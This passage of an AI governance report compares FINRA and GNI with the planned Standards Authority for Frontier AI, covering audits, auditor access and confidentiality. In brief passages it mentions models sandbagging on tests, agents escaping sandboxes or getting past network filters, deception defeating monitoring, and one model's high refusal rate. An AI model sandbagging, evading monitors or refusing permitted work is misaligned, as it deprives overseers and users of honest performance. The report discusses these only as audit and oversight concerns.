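FINRA's defenders answer that people from the industry understand the business and that the SEC can reject a rule that favours members. This power does less to prevent lax enforcement, because the SEC may never hear about a case FINRA chose not to pursue.

Member firms often have the opposite complaint, that FINRA is too harsh. In June 2026 two outside experts made 24 recommendations for its enforcement programme, including narrower demands for information and a limit on investigating some violations more than five years old. Cook promised to draw on them, according to National Law Review's *FINRA Considers Substantial Changes to Enforcement Program*. Some of these changes would make the process fairer, but a time limit might protect people whose frauds take years to discover.

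### Alpine Securities v. FINRA

The most sustained legal challenge to FINRA comes from Alpine Securities, a brokerage that FINRA accuses of stealing more than $54 million from its clients, which Alpine denies. In March 2022 FINRA fined the firm $2.3 million and ordered its expulsion. Alpine appealed and stayed in business. FINRA then tried to expel it through a faster procedure, alleging that it had violated a cease-and-desist order more than 35,000 times (InvestmentNews, *Supreme Court slaps down brokerage's appeal vs. FINRA expulsion case*).

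Alpine argued that FINRA exercises government power without the controls the Constitution requires, such as the president's power to appoint and remove its officials. FINRA says it is a private body that the SEC supervises.

In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA could not expel Alpine before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Sidley's *D.C. Circuit Enjoins FINRA from Expelling Member Before SEC Review* (2024) describes the ruling as narrow, because the majority did not decide whether FINRA's structure was constitutional. FINRA could continue its case against Alpine in the meantime. In 2025 the Supreme Court declined to review the ruling, and FINRA proposed changing its expulsion rules to match it.

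The case then returned to a trial court, where FINRA won on seven of eight claims on 23 April 2026. The judge held that FINRA was a private entity under sufficient SEC oversight, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. The judge had no jurisdiction over the remaining claim, that firms facing penalties have a right to a jury trial, and said Alpine would have to take it directly to an appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026). Alpine planned to appeal, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*.

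The jury question could still cause serious problems for FINRA. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the SEC must go before a jury to seek civil penalties for certain claims, including securities fraud. The court that ruled against Smith in June 2026 raised similar doubts about FINRA's hearings. In October another broker asked the Supreme Court to consider FINRA's power to impose fines (Corso, 2026, *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement*).

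A purely voluntary AI scheme would avoid most of these constitutional disputes, because its members would have agreed to its penalties by contract. If Congress made membership compulsory, a developer facing expulsion could sue on much the same grounds as Alpine. The 2024 ruling suggests that a government agency would need to review an expulsion before it took effect.

### What developers cannot copy by contract

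Frontier developers could agree among themselves to copy FINRA's fee formula, its regular examinations and its separate treatment of fines. Other features depend on statute:

- **Compulsory membership.** A contract binds only the companies that sign it.
- **Fees from every firm.** A private body can sue a member for unpaid dues, but it cannot charge a company that never joined.
- **Rules with the force of law.** Members can promise to follow a private standard, but it would not bind other developers.
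- **Expulsion from the market.** A developer expelled from a private scheme could keep training and selling models unless customers or governments refused to deal with it.
- **Industry-wide bars on individuals.** If rival developers privately agreed not to hire someone, they could break antitrust law.
- **Appeals to a public agency.** Developers could agree to arbitration, but they could not require the SEC or any other agency to hear their disputes.
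- **Legal protection for the regulator.** US courts generally shield FINRA from damages claims over its regulatory work, and the SEC's oversight gives it some protection from antitrust law. A private AI body could not give itself either protection.

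## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a private body, modelled on FINRA, that would write safety standards for frontier developers. It is tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published on 24 September 2026, reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. As far as reliable reporting shows, SAFA was still a plan in early December.

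Most of the public detail comes from unnamed sources in a story by The Information. Later articles largely repeat that story, so they add little independent support. Stan (2026) states in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the news site The Next Web had not verified the story. The fullest summary is 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, written for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

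### From Hassabis's proposal to a private plan

Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google's AI work, published the original idea in July 2026. He called for a US organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release. He left open whether it should be a self-regulatory organisation like FINRA or a partnership between companies and the government, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). He expected most of the money to come from industry, because the organisation would have to hire excellent technical staff and pay for computing power for large-scale tests.

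In August, Hassabis gave up his role running Google's AI efforts but remained chair of Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that he intended to spend more time on policy.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted a body with federal oversight, and the White House drafted an executive order to create one, but the order stalled. 李 attributes this to public opposition from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Nvidia's, Jensen Huang. Stan reports that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. Both accounts could be true, since the executives' opposition may have weakened that support. The White House reportedly told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. All of these reports rely on unnamed sources.

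OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body's name, launch date and list of functions emerged nine days later, without on-the-record confirmation.

A private body seems to have been the companies' second choice. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had publicly asked the US government to set formal safety standards and create a regulator. But once a private body exists, its founders may come to prefer it to a government regulator, and politicians may feel less pressure to create one.

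### What SAFA would do

According to 李, the working group planned four functions for SAFA:

- support outside testing of models before release
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- specify what the companies' existing voluntary commitments require in practice
- create a system for accrediting independent auditors and audit organisations

Defining the existing commitments may be the most useful of these in the short term. For example, a promise to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release does not specify which capabilities count, how hard testers should try to draw them out, or whether the developer must test again after giving the model better tools. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise to very different standards. If SAFA settled these points, auditors would have definite requirements to check, and outsiders could compare the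 results.

Common rules for incident reports could help developers warn each other of faults, as nuclear plants do through INPO. Agents from different developers can fail in similar ways. If one developer's agent got past a common kind of network filter, other developers could check their own filters without learning anything about how the agent was trained.

The working group had reportedly discussed possible leaders for the body, including Sriram Krishnan, a former AI policy adviser to President Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and investor David Friedberg. ETV Bharat reports that the companies had approached Krishnan and Prabhakar. 李 cautions that nobody had formally contacted some of the people on the list, and that some may have dropped out of consideration.

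Two possible scientific advisers would have conflicts of interest. Beth Barnes runs METR, which assesses Anthropic and has agreed to assess OpenAI, so she would advise a body that decides who is qualified to do METR's work. Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and Transluce can take disputes with OpenAI to a committee of that board. He also advises the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests AI models. Both know the subject unusually well, and barring everyone with such ties would exclude many of the best-qualified people. SAFA could still keep them out of decisions about their own organisations.

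### What the founders have not settled

SAFA has no public funding formula. Hassabis said industry should pay for most of it, but he said this before the current plan and did not specify how the cost would be divided. It is also unclear whether SAFA would pay auditors from a common fund or accredit auditors whom each developer then hires, as the Center for Offshore Safety does for oil companies. Under accreditation alone, developers could choose the most lenient accredited auditor.

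SAFA's own role in testing is also undecided. Some members of the working group reportedly think CAISI lacks the resources to examine increasingly complex models, and want SAFA to add more tests. They had not decided how to divide the work or avoid duplicating it. If SAFA both tested models and accredited other testers, it could compete with the organisations it approves. IATA accredited outside companies to audit airlines and later took over all the audits.

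Membership is the most contentious issue. The reported plan would leave Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download, out of the first round of evaluations. Their models could come under SAFA's standards later if they proved capable enough on tests written by SAFA. But as a private body, SAFA could not force Meta to hand over a model. Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and argues that each company should be responsible for its own products.

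Open-model developers worry about being shut out by rules that three competitors wrote for themselves. For example, a standard might require a developer to watch for misuse and cut off offenders. OpenAI can do this when customers use a model on its servers, but a developer has little control over a model that someone has downloaded. The requirement might be justified for a very dangerous model, but it would also remove a source of cheap competition.

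Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading US developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Cohere competes with them, so it has its own interest in weaker or different rules, but Gomez raises a good question about who gets to write the rules. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Andrew Ferguson, raised a similar concern after Dario Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety. Ferguson was "deeply suspicious" of companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

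The founders have not said what SAFA could do to a company that broke its rules. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating new organisations, which may not solve the problem. The forum's history gives some support to this view, since three of its four founders are now planning another body to do work they never gave the forum the power to do.

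### How closely does it resemble FINRA?

| | FINRA | SAFA, according to reports |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Federal statute | Agreement between companies |
| Government supervisor | SEC | None |
| Members | More than 3,000 firms, most of which must join | Three founders, with membership rules undecided |
| Standards | Most need SEC approval and then have the force of law | Private standards |
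| Who does the checking | FINRA's own examiners | Outside testers, with SAFA's own role undecided |
| Outside auditors | Not a central part of its work | SAFA would accredit them |
| Funding | Mainly fees based on income, staff and trading | No formula announced |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion from the market | Not announced |
| Appeals | SEC, then federal courts | Not announced |

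Apart from its legal powers, FINRA has the advantage that it could lose a member without serious harm. If one of SAFA's three founders left, SAFA would lose much of its authority and possibly a third of its income, so each founder could threaten to leave over a rule it disliked.

SAFA's daily work might be more like that of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal. The board registers the firms that audit listed companies, sets standards for their audits and inspects their work. A listed company still hires its own auditor, but the board can bar a careless auditor from this work. SAFA would need similar powers to review completed audits and withdraw accreditation, because checking an auditor's qualifications once would not reveal whether the auditor later became too friendly with a developer.

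### The White House Accord

Five days after The Information's story, President Trump signed the White House Accord with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It is a single page long. National Law Review describes its four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and use. These controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain access to computer systems in unintended ways.
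2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the internal and external reports and makes sure that managers act on them.

Suppose a developer has an alarm that should go off when an AI agent tries to leave its isolated environment. The internal team would check that the alarm was on and that someone responded to it. The outside auditor might try to trigger it without warning. If it failed, the board committee would ask why and follow up on the repair. Each layer could catch a mistake that the previous one missed, unless everyone relied on the same faulty evidence.

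Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it has no legal force, penalties or supervising agency. It also does not specify most of what would make an audit credible, including who qualifies as an auditor, what makes an auditor independent, which methods to use and whether anyone outside the company should see the results. A company can therefore hire and pay its own auditor and keep the report private.

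These gaps may help explain why Meta and Nvidia signed, even though their chief executives had opposed a new regulator. The White House Accord lets each company keep control of its own arrangements. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and good practice, but they did not create a joint fund or a body to choose auditors. The Accord is not yet a shared audit scheme, though it could become the basis for one.

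In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball took the agreement as a sign that the United States would stick with self-regulation. Its text, however, suggests that turning the commitments into law may eventually make sense.

The administration's AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October 2026 and had 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to answer questions about how the government should handle AI. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the task force asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and how to control models and hold people accountable for them.

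On 3 December the task force met the signatories, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, and set the first deadlines. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, gives these dates:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
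| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Semafor, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), reported that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement. The deadlines make it easier to check whether a company has kept its commitments. But the companies are supposed to hire auditors a month before they have minimum standards for the controls those auditors will examine. Until then, an auditor could gather evidence but would struggle to judge whether a company had passed.

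The deadline covers only the hiring of an auditor. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that nobody had set a date for completing an audit. The article, from a little-known technology site, adds that the companies would communicate with the task force through the Frontier Model Forum. If that is right, Nvidia and xAI would need a way to take part, since neither was an early member of the forum.

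Anthropic and OpenAI already had outside assessors, so the deadline may change more at the other signatories. Nvidia is the hardest to predict because it is mainly a chip maker. Its auditor might examine only the AI models Nvidia develops and leave out its chip business, which matters most to other developers.

SAFA could supply the auditor qualifications and testing methods that the White House Accord lacks. But Meta, Nvidia and xAI would then have to accept standards written by three of their competitors, or insist on a say in writing them.

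### Laws that could support a private scheme

Governments can support a private scheme without taking over its daily work. The simplest way is to require audits and let a private body decide who is qualified to carry them out, as US offshore drilling rules do. Alternatively, they can reward companies that volunteer for audits.

Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later advised the Trump White House, developed a version of this second approach in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). His proposal works as follows:

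1. A legislature authorises a public commission to license private regulators that are technically competent and independent of industry.
2. A developer chooses whether to seek certification from one of them. The private regulator publishes safety and security standards and audits the developer regularly.
3. A certified developer receives protection from civil lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing its models. It loses this protection if it behaves recklessly or deceitfully.
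4. The commission reviews the private regulators and can revoke the licence of one that ignores violations.

If a criminal used a certified model to shut down a hospital's computers and the hospital sued the developer, the developer could normally rely on its certificate to defeat the claim, unless it knew its safeguards were broken and hid this from its regulator.

Protection from lawsuits would stay valuable even if every developer joined the scheme, whereas the reputational benefit of joining would not. The private regulator could also withdraw that protection from one company without forcing the company to close, which makes the threat more credible than a threat to expel it from a whole market.

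People harmed by AI would lose some chances to claim compensation. They might accept this if certification prevented enough harm, but nobody has tested that trade. The value of the legal protection to developers is also uncertain. If courts rarely hold them responsible for their customers' crimes, they have little reason to accept demanding audits in return.

If developers can choose among competing private regulators, they may prefer the most lenient, much as Gujarat's factories did with their auditors. Ball relies on the public commission to prevent this, so the commission would need enough expertise to recognise a weak audit. SAFA might struggle to get a licence under his rules, because the companies it would oversee are setting it up.

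California state senator Jerry McNerney proposed a similar scheme in a 2025 bill, SB 813. The state's attorney general would approve private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", which would certify AI developers. Certification would give a developer some protection in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. An attorney general has legal powers that SAFA lacks, but would need technical staff to judge whether a private regulator's standards were strict enough.

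AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, was proposed by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out certain audits, and would let people report auditors' misconduct to the agency. Such a register would not guarantee good audits, but complaints about an auditor would reach someone other than the auditor's clients. It would work well alongside a private accreditation scheme, which might be reluctant to publicise failures by auditors it had approved.

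Existing law may make even a voluntary promise partly enforceable. The FTC can act against companies that deceive customers, and it has pursued businesses that falsely claimed to take part in privacy programmes. A developer that advertised a SAFA audit it had never undergone would risk similar action. The White House Accord would be much harder to enforce this way, because its terms are so vague that a company could usually argue it had met them.

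The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 also gives standards bodies limited antitrust protection. A body that follows open and balanced procedures and notifies the authorities of its work can avoid the triple damages that antitrust plaintiffs can normally win, but the companies that take part are not protected. SAFA's founders would therefore have good reason to admit other developers and independent experts to its standards committees, which would also help answer Gomez's complaint.

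### Speed and expertise, or public auditors?

An industry body could probably start work sooner than a new regulator. The White House order had stalled and Congress was moving slowly, while the three companies hoped to have SAFA running within months. The companies could also pay salaries that governments find hard to match and supply the computing power for large tests. Developers know their own systems well. Elon Musk has suggested that they test one another's models before release.

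A private tester has real advantages, but industry can also pay for expertise without controlling it. The NRC charges fees to the nuclear companies it regulates, and those fees cover most of its budget. Congress could fund CAISI similarly. The working group's doubts about CAISI's resources are a reason to pay for more staff there as well as to create a private tester. The people planning the private tester are not neutral judges of which option is better.

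In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) studied nine audit regimes in other industries to assess which audits of advanced AI governments should carry out themselves. They recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical audits, particularly those that require confidential access to a model, such as access to its internals, because the risks are severe, the information is sensitive and developers' claims are expensive to check. They also argue that public auditing capacity should grow with an industry's risk and market concentration. This could require hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU.

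With only six developers as possible clients, a private auditor cannot easily afford to lose one. A public auditor's salary does not depend on pleasing a developer, but the auditor may still hope for a job in the industry or come under political pressure, especially when the president has dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes".

Stein and colleagues think private auditors under public oversight may be more efficient than governments at checking a company's governance and security, or at testing a model only through its inputs and outputs. Robert Trager, one of the researchers, also co-wrote the study of nuclear power and aviation that favours voluntary industry schemes as part of AI governance. The two positions are compatible if private bodies do the more routine work and the government keeps the authority to inspect the most dangerous systems.

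That division seems better than leaving everything to SAFA. INPO needed the NRC's power at Peach Bottom, but the NRC also missed the damage at Davis-Besse, so the government should not simply replace one set of inspectors with another.

Foreign governments may also want more than a US industry scheme. Two days before The Information's story, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI, according to Stan. They would have little reason to rely on SAFA's accredited auditors if neither they nor the US government could check the auditors' work. CAISI could begin by repeating a random sample of the auditors' tests, which would take far fewer staff than auditing every developer.

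## Auditing confidential systems: the Global Network Initiative and proprietary AI models

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would oversee audits of secrets that its founders keep from each other. Internet companies have dealt with a milder version of this problem since 2008 through the Global Network Initiative (GNI). GNI, a non-profit, arranges outside assessments of how its members respond when governments demand users' data or order them to censor content.

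Internet companies and human rights groups barely trusted each other in 2006. Yahoo had given the Chinese authorities data about a journalist, Shi Tao, which led to his arrest, and Google was censoring its Chinese search engine. Both companies and Microsoft then helped to found the Global Network Initiative (GNI). By 2023 it had 90 members in 38 countries, including telecoms operators, campaign groups, academics and investors, according to *The GNI Principles at Work* (GNI, 2023).

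### A board that companies share with campaigners

Under the Global Network Initiative's *Governance Charter*, companies hold up to six of the thirteen board seats. Non-governmental organisations hold three, academics two, investors one, and an independent chair the last. Two-thirds of the board and at least half of each group must support any verdict on a company, as well as any decision to expel it or place it under special review. Special review gives the company at least 120 days to fix its problems.

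When every seat on the GNI board is filled, company members have six votes and need nine to clear a fellow company, so they need support from other board members. But four company members can block an expulsion even if the other nine board members all want it. A company cannot vote on its own assessment, but its competitors can.

Companies pay the Global Network Initiative (GNI) annual dues on a sliding scale based on revenue. They can first spend a trial year as observers, for 30% of the full fee and without an assessment, according to GNI's *Join GNI*. The dues support GNI itself, and each company pays separately for its own assessment, choosing an assessor from GNI's accredited list and negotiating the price. GNI therefore combines accreditation with payment by the audited company, as the offshore oil industry does.

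To get on the Global Network Initiative's (GNI) list of accredited assessors, an organisation must show that it knows human rights and auditing, submit the CVs of the people who will do the work, and attend GNI's training. It must renew its accreditation every two years. GNI's *Assessment FAQ* adds that assessors must follow a gifts policy and disclose possible conflicts of interest. For 12 months after an assessment, they cannot take a job with the company they assessed or do further GNI-related work for it.

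That ban is weaker than it looks because assessments take place only every two or three years. The same assessor can return for the next one, so it has a reason not to upset the client. Companies used only six of the eleven accredited assessors in the 2021/22 round, which gave the other five an even stronger reason to seem agreeable.

### What assessors see and what they can pass on

An assessor spends up to six months reading internal documents and interviewing staff. In 2021/22, assessors held about ten interviews per company. The assessor checks whether the company has suitable policies, then studies about eight cases to see how staff applied them. A case might concern an order to block a website or a demand for someone's messages.

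Campaigners, academics and investors suggest cases for each company. The company and the assessor agree on the final list, but the assessor must explain any suggested case left out. This seems to work, since 68 of the 88 cases in 2021/22 were chosen in response to such suggestions. A similar rule for AI would make it harder for a developer to steer its auditor away from a recent accident.

The rules for writing the report are less reassuring. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Assessment Toolkit* (2024) lets the company write the first draft of most sections, which the assessor then verifies and revises. Information can drop out at four points on its way to the public:

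1. The company can withhold material from the assessor if the law forbids disclosure, or to protect legal advice, users' privacy, contracts or trade secrets.
2. The assessor needs the company's permission to put non-public information in the report, and the company reviews the text twice.
3. The people who judge the company can read the report online but cannot download or print it. If they question the assessor, the assessor cannot reveal anything confidential that the report leaves out.
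4. GNI's public account combines cases and keeps most of them anonymous, and each company can remove its own non-public information.

Legal privilege, which keeps a client's conversations with its lawyers confidential, is a particular obstacle in Global Network Initiative assessments. Lawyers often decide how a company answers a government demand, so the best evidence of why it complied may be a memo that the assessor never sees.

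The main safeguard is that assessors must state whether they saw enough information to do their job, and must comment on any withheld information that materially affected their work. Board members then at least know where the evidence is limited, even if they cannot find out what was withheld.

The process is also slow. The 2021/22 round covered events up to October 2021, and GNI published its findings two years later. GNI has since tried to give companies quicker advice by letting them present a current dilemma to a GNI committee before their assessment. The assessor later checks that the presentation was accurate. Frontier developers could use a similar process to discuss a risky release while they can still change it.

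### A test that nobody seems to fail

The board of the Global Network Initiative (GNI) decides whether a company is trying in good faith to follow GNI's principles and is improving. The digital rights group Access Now reported in *Access welcomes the first round of GNI assessments* that the board found Google, Microsoft and Yahoo compliant. GNI announced the same result for all five companies in the 2015/16 round. Eleven companies took part in each of the next two rounds, and none appears to have failed.

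A test of good faith and improvement is hard to fail, because a company that starts with poor practices can pass by making them somewhat better. The assessment also does not judge whether a company handled any particular case correctly, so a company could hand over a dissident's messages when it should have refused and still get a favourable verdict. Companies may also pass because only conscientious ones join, or because others improve before the board votes.

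GNI defends this standard by arguing that technology and laws change too quickly for a fixed rating to mean much. It also tells companies to avoid the words "pass" and "compliance" when they announce their results. This guidance accurately reflects how little the verdict proves, but it makes the verdict less useful to someone choosing between two companies.

The assessors' recommendations may do more good than the verdict. Companies must report what they did about earlier recommendations and explain why they rejected any. But outsiders cannot see most of this. Sarah Labowitz and Michael Posner ran a human rights centre at New York University that left GNI in 2016. In their resignation letter, *NYU Center for Business and Human Rights resigns its membership* (2016), they called for "a credible and transparent system" for evaluating companies. They also thought GNI had too few staff and too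 little money.

### Why the Electronic Frontier Foundation left

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group and founding member of GNI, resigned on 10 October 2013. Newly public documents about surveillance by the US National Security Agency had shown that companies were receiving secret government orders they could not discuss, even in GNI's confidential meetings.

EFF (2013) said it could no longer sign joint statements that depended on knowing how secure the companies' products were. It also doubted that audits, "no matter how independent", would uncover weaknesses that governments had secretly created.

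Suppose a secret order forces a company to weaken the encryption in one of its products. The company cannot tell its assessor, who reads the privacy policy, interviews the engineers and finds nothing wrong. The assessor then reports in good faith having had enough access. A rule that assessors must declare gaps in their access does not help if they do not know a gap exists.

EFF still credited GNI with helping to make companies more aware of censorship and surveillance, and promised to keep cooperating with it. It was not reacting to a lenient verdict, since the first results came three months later, in GNI's *Public report on the independent assessment process for Google, Microsoft and Yahoo* (2014).

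AI auditors could face the same obstacle if a developer does classified work for a government. A private scheme cannot overrule a secrecy order. It could ask the government to clear a few auditors to examine such work, and it could state in its public reports that classified systems were outside the audit.

### What an auditor of AI models needs to see

GNI's assessors mostly need documents and conversations. An AI auditor also needs access to the systems. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about one part of a company, such as its public chatbot, but wrong about its overall risk. To avoid such errors, auditors may need several kinds of access:

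- **Weights and internal activity.** A model may deliberately perform badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Its answers alone may not reveal this, but auditors may find signs of it by examining the calculations inside the model.
- **Training data and logs.** These can show whether a developer trained a model on the questions later used to test it, or rewarded it for behaviour that the developer says it discourages.
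- **Unreleased checkpoints.** A checkpoint is a saved version of a model. Auditors need versions that the public never sees, including some without safety training or filters, to learn what could happen if those protections failed.
- **Monitoring logs and settings.** A developer can change a system's risk without changing the model, by giving it a new tool or relaxing a filter. Logs show which protections were running and whether anyone responded to an alarm.
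- **Computing records.** If a developer cannot account for a large amount of computing power, it may have trained or run a model that it did not disclose.
- **Staff.** Employees can explain whether people follow the written rules when a launch is running late.

Developers have good reason to be nervous about giving this much access. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have taken AI research from at least two frontier companies. But auditors can use much of this material without removing it. For example, they can test a model's weights on the developer's own computers. A training method is harder to protect, because an auditor who understands it can remember it after leaving.

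### Four levels of assurance

Not every audit needs all this access. Brundage and colleagues set out what each of their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) requires. The costs in the table are their very rough estimates.

| Level | Length | Main access | What auditors could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Outputs of several versions of one system, with filters on and off, and some internal documents | Deliberate concealment, or practices that differ from the documents | $300,000–$600,000 |
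| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Partial access to systems' internals, samples of training logs, computing records, safety documents and staff from several teams | Problems outside the samples, hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data, continuous monitoring and any relevant staff or decision | Deception that defeats the monitoring or involves several parties | Several million dollars a year |
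| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, checks on hardware, short-notice inspections and several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

For example, suppose a developer says it has trained no large models in secret. An AAL-1 auditor mostly has to believe this. An AAL-2 auditor can check samples of computing records, but might miss a training run outside the samples. At AAL-3 the auditor tracks all major use of computing power, and at AAL-4 several teams also check that nobody has tampered with the chips or the records.

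Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as the next goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of the year. They gave early 2027 as a possible date for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, but only if serious investment began soon. METR's work inside Anthropic looks closest to AAL-2. It does not meet AAL-3, which requires full access to every model, because Anthropic withholds details of its models' architecture.

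AAL-3 also requires someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor. A common fund would make payment less direct, but if the developers supply all its money, a strict reader could say that they are still paying. A joint scheme might need contributions from donors or governments to meet this condition.

Findings go out of date even at a higher level, and an AI audit on GNI's timetable would mostly describe models no longer in use. To keep findings current, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check different things at different intervals. Auditors might review a company's management and safety culture once or twice a year, look again after each major training run or serious incident, and use software to watch for changes in how a public model behaves.

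### When rivals run the body that holds their secrets

A developer in a joint scheme has to trust its auditor, as in any audit, and also a body that its competitors fund and help to govern. If OpenAI's full audit report went to the scheme's board, people from Google and Anthropic could read it.

GNI can let rival companies judge each other's reports because the reports leave out trade secrets. Its lawyers also check every report for antitrust problems before the reviewers see it. But if an AI report left out technical secrets, the board might be unable to tell whether a safeguard works.

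Even a discreet auditor can pass on a secret by accident. Suppose an auditor learns at Anthropic that a certain kind of training makes models less deceptive. At OpenAI the next month, the auditor asks whether the company has tried it. OpenAI's engineers now know what to investigate, even though the auditor showed them no documents. This leak might make both companies' models safer. If the training made models more capable instead, Anthropic would have lost a valuable advantage.

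**Separate audit teams** reduce this risk. Companies planning a merger often use "clean teams", whose members can see confidential information but take no part in decisions where it could create a conflict of interest. An AI scheme could assign a separate team to each developer and make people wait before they move to a rival. No team could then compare developers directly, but the scheme could recover some of that benefit if every team ran the same tests and sent only the scores to a central reviewer.

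Auditors can work at the developer's offices, on computers that record what they open, which makes it harder to copy files. But the developer might then see which tests they run and train its models to pass them. One way to prevent this is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip where an auditor's test can run on a developer's model without either side seeing the other's material. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software from OpenMined, a non-profit, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

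**Keeping developers' staff off their rivals' audits** is simpler. INPO borrows engineers from other utilities, but frontier developers compete too closely for that. The rule should extend to the board. GNI asks only the assessed company to stay out of the vote, but an AI scheme would do better to exclude every developer and leave the decision to independent members. AAL-3 calls for an oversight body that reads unredacted reports, which a board full of competitors could not safely do.

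**Sharing only grades or general lessons** lets the other members benefit without seeing the evidence. A grade reveals very little. A lesson such as "check that agents cannot get past your network filter" is more useful, but in a small scheme it may not stay anonymous. If SAFA had three members and circulated a warning about one of them, each unaffected member would know that the fault lay with one of the other two. Publishing lessons in batches, some time after the audits, would make identification harder, but urgent faults would have to be reported sooner.

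Declared redactions show readers where evidence is missing. METR and Transluce already have some rights of this kind. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification. If a developer withheld its monitoring logs without good reason, for example, the auditor could treat the monitoring as unproven. This would give developers a reason to grant access, but someone outside the company would need to settle disputes about whether a refusal was reasonable.

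These safeguards will probably work better for documents and model weights than for ideas, because logging every file an auditor opens does not stop them from remembering a clever method. The most practical response is to show such methods to as few people as possible, and only when a finding depends on them.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

Rivals can also check each other's models without a joint body. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results that August. Each gave the other access through its ordinary developer interface and relaxed some of the outer safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

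Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. It found o3 at least as well behaved overall as its own models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with harmful requests. Most models from both companies were sometimes too eager to agree with the user. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which were good at following a developer's instructions when a user's instructions conflicted with them. The Claude models were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting some attempts to get around their safety training. In tests of factual accuracy, they refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, which avoided many mistakes but made them less helpful.

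The exercise showed that competitors can exchange useful criticism without handing over their weights or training data. Each company's tests could also reveal faults that the other had not thought to look for. But in the terms used above, the exercise was a pair of model evaluations and not an audit, because it covered only models that were already public, and neither company inspected the other's security, internal models or release decisions.

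The testers were not independent either. A company might exaggerate a rival's faults to win customers, or play them down in the hope of gentle treatment in return. Publishing both sets of results discourages the cruder distortions, since the other company can object. A joint scheme could still use developers' tests on one another's models by collecting tests from every developer and having independent auditors run them.

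### Few auditors with few clients

With so few developers, protecting their secrets makes auditors less independent, and vice versa. Suppose three developers each need two auditing organisations. If no organisation can work for more than one developer, the scheme needs six, and each depends on a single client. If every organisation can work for all three, the scheme needs only two and neither depends on a single client, but both hold the secrets of all three developers.

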